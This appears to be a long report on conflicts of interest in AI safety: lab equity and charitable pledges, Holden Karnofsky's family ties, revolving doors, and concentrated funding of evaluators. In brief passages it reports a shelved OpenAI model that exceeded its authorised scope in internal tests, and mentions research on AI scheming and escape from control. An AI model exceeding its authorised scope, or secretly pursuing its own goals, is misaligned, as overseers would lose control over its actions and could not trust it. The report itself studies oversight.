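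A fall of 10% is not extreme. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and lost about 9% on the second. For employees of Google DeepMind or Meta, d would usually be smaller. If a cancelled launch took 10% off the value of the AI business, and that business made up a fifth of the parent company's value, the parent's shares would fall by about 2%. The researcher in the first row would then expect to lose $1,000.

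The formula leaves out the chance that she loses her job for objecting. If that chance is 2% and she has $2 million in unvested shares, she should expect to lose another $40,000, eight times the first figure. Many employees probably worry more about losing their jobs than about the share price. If they were paid only in cash, they would have no unvested shares to lose, but they would still risk losing their salaries.

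A reckless launch can lower a lab's share price more than caution does. Suppose a delay would certainly cost shareholders 2% of the value of their shares, while an immediate release carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost them 60%. The release costs 3% on average, so a shareholder who thinks only of money should prefer the delay. Owning shares can therefore encourage people to care about harms that would embarrass the company within a year or two.

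Owning shares in a lab gives people much less incentive to weigh the full harm of a catastrophe than that of a smaller accident, because a share can't fall below zero. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warned investors of incidents with damages so large that it could not obtain insurance for them. If an accident did $15 trillion of damage and wiped out a company worth $1.5 trillion, the shareholders as a group would bear a tenth of the cost, and everyone else would bear the rest. Shareholders might also be among the victims, but so might people who own no shares.

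Bias need not be proportional to expected loss. Hardly anyone works out p before forming an opinion, and the auditors showed signs of bias with no money at stake. A researcher who plans to buy a house with her shares may be thinking about the whole $5 million, however unlikely her objection is to affect it. A founder may be less affected than the table suggests. According to Financial Express, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, worth about $280 million at $83 a share. After that, another billion would change little in a founder's daily life, and keeping control of the company may matter more.

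### Two employees on their own shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide the character and values of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that. Scholl asked him in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity.

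Carlsmith replied that he thought the conflict was real. Equity might bias his beliefs about risk, and it might also give him a reason to act against the world's interest even if his beliefs were accurate, since he could see that a pause was right and still not want to lose money on it. He agreed that refusing the equity would do much to solve both problems, and would let other people see that he had done so. But he pointed out that a salary can have similar effects on someone afraid to annoy an employer.

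He weighed this against being able to donate the money, pay for his own projects, help his family, perhaps raise children, and choose his next job more freely. He said some of these reasons were selfish. His "best-guess plan" was to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and sell it or give it up if he later decided he should. He also planned to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

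He was less sure what the general rule should be. Paying everyone at a lab in cash would remove this source of bias. Paying only safety staff in cash would remove it for them, provided their total pay stayed comparable with other people's. He was more doubtful about expecting safety researchers to turn down equity while the labs changed nothing else. They would then earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose that work instead.

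Carlsmith's argument is persuasive about the rule but weaker about his own case. He treats the conflict as a drawback he can reconsider later, but by then he will have spent longer at the company and may have far more to lose. Anthropic's value rose severalfold in the year after he joined. Committing in advance, for example to a date by which he would sell, would have relied less on his future judgement. In his favour, he had published most of his views on AI risk before he had any stake in the company, so readers can check whether they change.

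Drake Thomas, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, took a different position in the same discussion. He said he could not remember ever thinking about his equity when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He said his social environment, his secure high-status job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings put real pressure on his thinking, but he believed his shares contributed a tiny fraction of the total. He thought a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times as much effect on a person's views.

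Another commenter objected that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. Research on the bias blind spot supports the objection, and Thomas accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him. His claim about colleagues is easier to defend, and Moore et al.'s experiment with paid advisers gives it weak support. But even if friends matter ten times as much as shares, that is no reason to keep the shares, because a lab can change how it pays its staff much more easily than it can influence their friendships.

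A third Anthropic employee said that before joining, he wrote down what would make him quit and resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He could still misjudge whether Anthropic has done something on the list, but having the list makes it harder for him to change his standards later without noticing.

Most of these personal accounts come from Anthropic. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have been less visible in the discussion, but their shares may affect them just as much. If anything, a company is easier to trust on this point when its employees argue about their conflicts in public.

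### Shares promised to charity

Some employees answer the charge of bias by promising their shares to charity. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give away half of his, and he expected to donate most of the rest. Anthropic encouraged such pledges by matching them. According to Thomas, it added three dollars for every dollar given by relatively early employees, on up to 50% of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar given by later employees, on up to 25%.

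A pledge reduces what the employee could personally lose, but the match increases the total that depends on the company. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and her charities can expect $20 million, including $15 million from Anthropic. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a 10% drop costs her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $1 million and the charities nothing. A later employee with the same holding who pledges a quarter would lose $750,000 in such a drop, and her charities would lose $500,000.

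A pledge to donate the money changes the kind of conflict without removing it. A good charity's income is also a secondary interest, and it may be harder to guard against than greed. Someone who notices she is hoping for a launch because it will make her rich has an obvious reason to distrust that hope. If the money will buy malaria nets, she may feel virtuous for hoping. If she plans to fund AI safety research with it, she may start to see a high share price as a safety measure in itself.

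Thomas agreed that pledged money is still a source of bias, but he argued that his own pledge adds almost nothing to it. Other employees who want to support similar causes hold far more equity than he does, so he would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he owned no shares. This is a good defence of his pledge, but it makes the wider problem look worse. If he is right, anyone who cares about the same causes has nearly the same charitable interest, including evaluators paid in cash and people outside the company, such as those at the organisations that hope to receive the money.

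Donors could end most of this conflict by giving their shares early to charities that sell them at once. But Thomas believes that many employees who could sell shares in earlier tender offers used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, increasing their stake in the company so that they could donate more later. Tax rules made this especially effective if the share price rose.

The co-founders have promised the most. Each has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. In October, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the listing could double their fortunes. The table counts only the fifth that they would keep, which probably understates their conflict of interest. The founders presumably also care about the $16 billion that each would give away, because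 they want to do good with it. The table also assumes that they will honour the pledge. One sceptic in the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety donors come, wrote that he knew of no legal mechanism that binds the founders, and that very rich people seldom give away as much as they promise.

A donor can keep voting power over shares after giving them away. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. The shares are worth about $384 million at the listing price, and the funds can't revoke his right to vote them.

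### Decisions that cost a lab money

The people who run a lab are usually among those with the most to lose when it gives up revenue, so a decision to do so for safety is some evidence that their holdings do not fully determine their decisions. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a flagship product, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it was competing hard for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters, citing a report in The Wall Street Journal, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

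The decision may not have been against OpenAI's commercial interest, though. Business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a serious accident shortly before a listing could have cost investors more than a delay, so people who cared only about the share price might have made the same choice. Outsiders also hear about the launches a lab cancels more often than about the doubtful test results it accepts, so a few public cancellations can't show how often it accepts such results.

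Carlsmith believes that Anthropic took costly steps in the past to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. There is some evidence that early investors took this for a lasting commitment, though the company has since changed course. He concludes that its reluctance was genuine but could be overcome. He is wary of any plan that depends on Anthropic acting well at a crippling cost to its business, and wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

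On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Critics can quote the promise if he breaks it, but it was easy to make. Anthropic had described its plans rather differently to investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Many safety researchers consider that one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt.

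Anthropic also has bills to pay, whether or not its staff own shares. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Paying every evaluator in cash would not remove those commitments or the pressure from managers who have to find the money. A lab would give better evidence that it can resist that pressure if it held back a model when the test results were ambiguous, no accident had made the news, and a competitor was already selling something similar.

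## Do friendships, marriages and hopes of a job soften criticism?

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who played down the effect of his shares, thought his social surroundings influenced him far more. If he is right, paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would leave most of the problem in place, because it would not change their personal ties. These ties are also harder to study than shareholdings, because few people make them public. Holden Karnofsky's are unusually well documented, partly because he has disclosed many of them himself. That exposes him to more criticism than people who have kept similar ties private.

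### From a grant to OpenAI to a job at Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

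When explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy also counted the existing relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate. It wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer, and it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It did not say which advisers it relied on, so they may not have been the two who worked at OpenAI.

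Open Philanthropy's main argument for the grant was that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on reducing risk. That was a good forecast of OpenAI's importance, and a funder with no personal ties could have made the same grant for the same reason. But because of those ties, outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have been as generous to a company full of strangers.

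In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason, and also argues that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. Open Philanthropy kept a few disclosures up, including the one about OpenAI. A critic later observed that if the same situation arose again, the public might never hear of it.

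Staff still had to disclose their ties internally. Under the rules that Open Philanthropy summarised on its website in 2025, anyone investigating a grant had to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors whose affairs might overlap with their work. Its lawyers then decided what to do, from telling the people who approve the grant to taking the investigator off it. These rules cover friendships, which rules about money alone do not. However, the lists are private, so outsiders have to trust that Open Philanthropy applied the rules well.

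Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. During that time his partner, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario both became vice presidents of the company he was helping to oversee. The siblings left in late 2020 with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic.

By 2023 Karnofsky, now married to Daniela, was exploring safety standards that AI companies would first apply to themselves and governments might later enforce. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, warned that self-regulation can end up designed mostly to look helpful and keep real regulation away. The critic expected a conflict of interest to affect Karnofsky mainly through self-deception, and asked how he would handle it.

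He replied that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He often opened meetings by mentioning the marriage in case the other person didn't know. He wrote that he might limit himself to giving advice, without formal powers, or decide that he could not work in the area at all. He also pointed out that AI company employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, would be advising on the same standards, and that nobody could exclude them all. That is a fair defence of taking part, but it is less convincing about how much influence he should have, because listeners expect a lab employee to favour the lab but might take a philanthropist for a neutral party.

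### Why he thought selling the shares would change little

In April 2024 Karnofsky left the staff of Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. The separation was incomplete because he kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

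One reader thought the conflict was more alarming in someone who influenced national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. The reader asked whether he had considered converting the equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of it, and that the decision was hers. The shares also carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them all could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also argued that a sale would make little difference to his conflict, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no".

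The argument about voting rights was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it arranged for one special share with no economic value to carry the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express. Unless founders must keep ordinary shares to have that vote, Daniela Amodei could now sell or donate most of hers and lose little control.

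Karnofsky was probably right that selling his wife's shares would do little for his reputation for impartiality, but it could still improve his judgement. He would have a reason to spare her company embarrassment even if she owned none of it. The shares also give him a reason to care about its price, and that reason has grown much stronger. They were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, including about $4 billion that she has not pledged to charity.

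He called the conflict significant, said it was not going away, and left readers to decide how much to discount his arguments. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of his wife's shares. If so, his advocacy went against his financial interest, which is some evidence of sincerity. But he was not proposing that Anthropic stop while others carried on, which would have cost the company much more.

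The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, also discloses his marriage and his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. While at Carnegie, he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, also titled *Holden Karnofsky*. That policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of increasingly powerful models.

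### After he joined the company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began working on the policy itself. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the company had not announced the hire, though he had updated his LinkedIn profile. His manager was Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than his wife or brother-in-law. This avoids the most obvious kind of favouritism, but Kaplan is also a co-founder who has worked with both of them for years.

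In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped several commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky had argued for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky said specific commitments had been a mistake and aspirational goals are better. In 2024 Karnofsky had described his work as promoting "precommitments" to have protections ready in time, or to pause until they were. He came to favour looser commitments after he joined Anthropic, which would have to keep them.

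This is the most serious evidence against Karnofsky, but it has more than one explanation. Anthropic argued that holding back alone would not make the world safer if competitors pressed on, and that governments had been slow to act. Someone with no stake could reach that view. Karnofsky was already married to Anthropic's president when he was promoting firm commitments, so the marriage alone can't explain why he changed his mind. His job, the value of the shares, the information he could see and the state of the race between companies had all changed since then. Nobody can tell from one person's case how much each of these mattered.

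Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly and in advance, but thinks it broke promises other people had relied on. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those promises, but he had championed the general approach as an outsider. People who found the approach reassuring may have trusted it more because it came from a philanthropist.

An earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, shows how much his current approach leaves to judgement. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he said that if he ran an AI company and saw concrete signs that an extremely powerful model was trying to do harm, he would want no part in continuing. If he only suspected it, his decision would depend on whether a pause would prompt regulation and persuade other companies to stop, or just make people laugh. These questions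 are sensible but very hard to answer, so an honest person with a family stake in one answer could easily talk himself into it.

### A community that lives and works together

Karnofsky's ties are closer than most, but such ties are common. More than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in the San Francisco group house he shared with the Amodeis, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile. Dario Amodei discovered effective altruism through GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded. In a comment under Karnofsky's post about moving to Carnegie, a writer who was evidently Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, thanked Daniela for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting.

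Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the wider field in similar terms. AI safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it would be hard to find one in the Bay Area who has no close friends or lovers at a frontier lab or in their own office. Some people in the effective altruism and rationalist movements live with, date and talk online to hardly anyone outside those movements. Funders belong to the same circle. Christiano, who left OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

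Newcomers usually enter the field through people already in it. A training programme called MATS pairs them with mentors, and applications to it have grown roughly twentyfold in three years. A young researcher's mentor may later be her reference, her colleague or the author of work she ought to criticise. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. He is surely right, and hiring acquaintances saves time for people in a hurry, but each such hire makes the group a little more alike.

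Academic conferences would expose this work to people from outside the circle, but many safety researchers skip them. When the computer scientist David Krueger asked why, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." They often publish instead on LessWrong, an online forum where discussion is fast and detailed but readers tend to share the same assumptions. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blaming the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The method may deserve the enthusiasm, but a funder who asked several friends about it might mistake their agreement for independent judgments when they had all picked up the opinion from the same people.

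A shared worldview can make people too frightened as well as too trusting. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They worried that a small, close-knit group that already expects AI to go rogue will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Someone who shares this fear of AI and has friends at the labs may exaggerate the danger of the technology and still go easy on the people building it.

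When Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he thought the company might be something of an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the opinions around them. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views. But he would not promise to resist every change that brought his views closer to his colleagues', since some of their beliefs might be correct. That is sensible, but it means he has to judge from inside the group which of its opinions he has good reason to adopt.

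Carlsmith also raised the concern that so many safety researchers work at Anthropic that others may become less willing to criticise it. By joining he added to their number, and he could not solve that problem by watching his own thinking. An outsider who criticises the company's safety claims is now quite likely to be criticising a friend's work. In the discussion of his equity, one commenter accepted that friends may distort judgement more than shares do, but drew the opposite conclusion to Thomas's, arguing that a lab employee should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for handling friends' influence. The commenter added that AI pessimists need such a plan too.

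Some critics are willing to lose friends. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, called Carlsmith a "sellout" in an interview with Liron Shapira (Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*) and said that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. She clearly hasn't let the community's manners restrain her. But harsh criticism isn't always accurate, and by her rule nothing Carlsmith does at the company could count in his favour. Shapira, who told his audience that he belongs to her organisation, did push back when she speculated about other people's motives.

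### What friendship does to oversight

Company directors are a useful comparison because they are supposed to supervise a chief executive whom many of them know socially. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of about a hundred of the largest American companies. The usual definition of an independent director excludes people with financial or family ties. Hwang and Kim added a social test, based on whether the director and the chief executive shared, for example, a university, military service or a home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% also passed the social test. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive when the company did badly.

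Hwang and Kim measured shared background rather than actual friendship, and a powerful chief executive might arrange both a friendly board and a large salary. An experiment by Jacob Rose and colleagues (2014), *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, avoids the second problem. They asked experienced directors about cutting a company's research budget, which would raise its earnings enough for the chief executive to receive a bonus. Directors told to imagine the chief executive as a friend accepted deeper cuts, and still deeper ones when the friendship would be disclosed publicly, perhaps because they felt that disclosure had fulfilled their duty.

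Friendly boards have advantages too, because an executive will tell a friend about a problem that she would hide from an inspector. Breno Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with better stock market reactions to a takeover when the company most needed advice, and with worse reactions when it most needed monitoring.

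A lab that wants help making a model safer may therefore do well to ask its friends, who will hear about the awkward results and can speak frankly in private. But those friends are a poor choice to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wanted Karnofsky both to encourage safety research at OpenAI and to oversee the company as a director. His friendships probably helped with encouraging research but not with oversight.

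### The hope of a job

Someone who might like to work at a lab has an interest in its goodwill even if it has never paid or threatened her and nobody there knows she exists. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Suppose that a researcher at a nonprofit could earn $300,000 a year more at a lab and would stay for four years. If a blunt article about the lab lowered her chance of an offer from 20% to 15%, publishing it would cost her an average of $60,000 in pay.

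Researchers have studied the same temptation in other fields, where it is called the revolving door. Credit analysts rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some later go to work for a company they rated. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts became more generous to their future employers than the other agencies were. They did not become more generous to the other companies they rated, so the cause was probably not general leniency or a better grasp of the economy.

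In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. These patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less. This is more worrying than the result for credit analysts, because examiners who hope for a job but never get one can also be lenient, and a count of people who changed jobs would miss them.

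By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts and found that those who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively. Winning hard cases shows future employers that a lawyer is good at her work.

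The three studies are easier to reconcile given the differences between the likely employers. The analysts and examiners were judging companies that might hire them, and those companies gained directly from a lenient decision. The lawyers were mostly heading for firms that defend companies in such cases. A law firm loses nothing when a future recruit wins against another firm's client, and the win may make the firm more interested in hiring her.

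AI labs resemble both kinds of employer. They need people who can find dangerous flaws in models, so an outside tester who breaks a lab's safeguards demonstrates skills that labs want. They have much less use for someone who argues in public that the company should not exist. Hopes of a job might therefore lead people to test models harder but judge a lab's strategy, honesty or trustworthiness more leniently. Nobody seems to have tested this idea. Carlsmith's case fits it loosely. Anthropic hired him despite his public warnings about its technology, but he also thought the company was probably doing more good than harm.

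Many people move between working at labs and judging them, in both directions. Transformer reports Christiano's and Hilton's moves, and the government officials' moves are on the public record.

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, then the Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body | Anthropic, 2025 |
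| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister who set up the UK's AI Safety Institute | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded; then the US government's testing body |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | Head of the Alignment Research Center |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Safety Institute |

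METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, so its staff have personal ties to the companies they test, separate from the problems that grants to evaluators raise. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. Someone who moves from a lab to an evaluator brings knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but may also bring old loyalties or a grudge. There seems to be no public count of people who have moved from evaluators to labs.

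None of these moves shows that anyone treated a lab leniently in order to be hired. Kelly or Sunak might have made the same decisions in office if no lab had employed a former official. A researcher could test whether evaluators are lenient towards future employers by copying Cornaggia and colleagues and comparing each evaluator's judgements of the lab that later hired her with other people's judgements of the same lab. That would require many evaluators to rate the same labs on the same scale, which they do not yet do.

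Disclosure rules also work poorly for hopes of a future job. Open Philanthropy's list of interests that staff had to disclose named past employers, but it covered employers they hoped to join only under a general heading for any other interests. Few people would tell their manager that they would like to work somewhere else. A cooling-off period, which makes officials wait before joining a company they have overseen, at least does not depend on their disclosing that they hope to work there.

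### Do people at labs see less danger?

If friendships and hopes of a job soften people's judgement, lab employees and those close to them might give lower estimates of the risk. No published survey seems to have included enough staff from each lab to check this properly. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe. Only 44 replied, too few to compare employers reliably, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

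When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he had the impression that he was substantially more worried about AI systems escaping human control than the typical person there, including its leaders. But his colleagues may have been less worried before they joined, and even a survey would have trouble separating that from the effect of working there. Studying departures would not help much either, because Anthropic loses so few people. According to Freedom Bunker, the company put its "regrettable attrition" at 1% over the year to September 2026. That could mean that its staff remain convinced, or that they have friends and unvested shares there.

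Comparing lab staff with outside safety researchers would also be less informative than it seems, because people in the two groups have often shared mentors, houses and employers. If staff at METR and Anthropic gave the same estimate of the danger, they might both be right, or they might have learned it from the same people. A survey would be more useful if it asked respondents where their close friends and partners work and which labs they have applied to.

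## Are evaluators and safety nonprofits independent of the labs they judge?

Nonprofits do much of the outside work of testing AI models and studying their dangers. Even if their staff own no lab shares and have no friends at the labs, they need donors to pay salaries, and some of the largest donors own part of a lab. They also need a lab's permission to examine its models before release.

### Who pays for safety work

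Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides most of the money from the main AI safety funders. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The estimates for each main funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $550 million in 2025, of which Coefficient gave about 72%, and $1.8 billion in 2026, of which it should give about 56%. These shares are rough, because many of the bulletin's figures are guesses and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The bulletin also leaves out governments and the labs' own safety teams.

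The falling share probably makes the field look more diverse than it is, because Coefficient also advises other donors. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff mentions dozens of them, some with billions to give. If several donors take the same advice, a group the adviser rates poorly may get nothing from any of them.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that Coefficient holds a concentrated share of the funding and asks others to correct its blind spots. It adds that Coefficient's main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, sometimes turns down opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. It says, for example, that some conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures. One couple's preferences can therefore affect which groups grow, though this example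 has nothing to do with protecting a lab.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. If a group's limit is one half, it can take a dollar from Coefficient for every dollar it raises elsewhere. If the limit is one third, it can take only 50 cents. Such limits are hard to keep because, as the Coefficient grantmaker admits, money from other sources is scarcer.

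Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, depends on Coefficient for almost all its donations. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists gifts of $70,000 or more since 2022. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Nearly half of that arrived in October 2026, apparently as the first part of a three-year, $68 million grant. Epoch also earns an undisclosed amount in fees, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower.

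*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single dominant funder is a single point of failure, and that people who think independently in separate organisations hedge better than the same people in one office. Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who check each decision, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets good projects start sooner, but leaves fewer people to notice if a grantmaker is being generous to a friend or is wary of embarrassing one.

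### Donors who own part of a lab

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also makes safety grants. Outsiders don't reliably know how much of Anthropic either man still owns. Epoch also lists about $1.2 million from Tallinn and his fund, so only about $1 million of its $50 million came from donors other than Tallinn, his fund and Coefficient. Almost all of Epoch's donations therefore come through funders whose main backers have had a stake in one of the companies it measures. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's profits pay for Epoch, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook.

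Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. When critics on LessWrong asked why someone worried about AI would invest in it, he called the criticism fair but defended his policy. He said that prominent founders can easily raise money without him, that he gives more away when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. Epoch gives this last reason for holding AI and semiconductor shares itself.

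This makes sense as financial planning, but it does not address bias, because the investor still profits when the company succeeds. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans, but he also worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour.

Tallinn's giving is some evidence that investors will sometimes fund work that doesn't help their shares. According to the bulletin, his priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Most of these would probably make AI companies less valuable. But his fund gave about $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the bulletin's figure for Coefficient, so it can't do much to balance the field's funding.

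Lab wealth also reaches safety groups more directly. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026, about 14% of the year's total. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team that handles this giving.

People at Anthropic may soon give far more. The seven co-founders' pledges are worth about $110 billion at the listing price, more than sixty times what all the funders in the bulletin expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of the money will presumably go to global health, animal welfare and other causes, and the lock-up prevents the founders from selling shares for up to a year. But if they gave safety groups 1% of the pledged money each year, that would be about as much as Coefficient gives now.

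This money could create a problem for Anthropic's safety policy. In the 2026 version, the company recommends that independent bodies review major developers' safety claims and, according to Transformer, requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has written that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. Counting employees' gifts as a financial interest could disqualify the groups best able to check Anthropic, but not counting them would make the requirement much weaker than it seems.

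### Rules on taking lab money

The evaluator METR has tightened its rules on donations from lab employees over time. In an early fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026, it had ruled out donations from executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice. METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier lab's employees or at their direction. This rule is easier to apply because METR doesn't have to decide who counts as senior.

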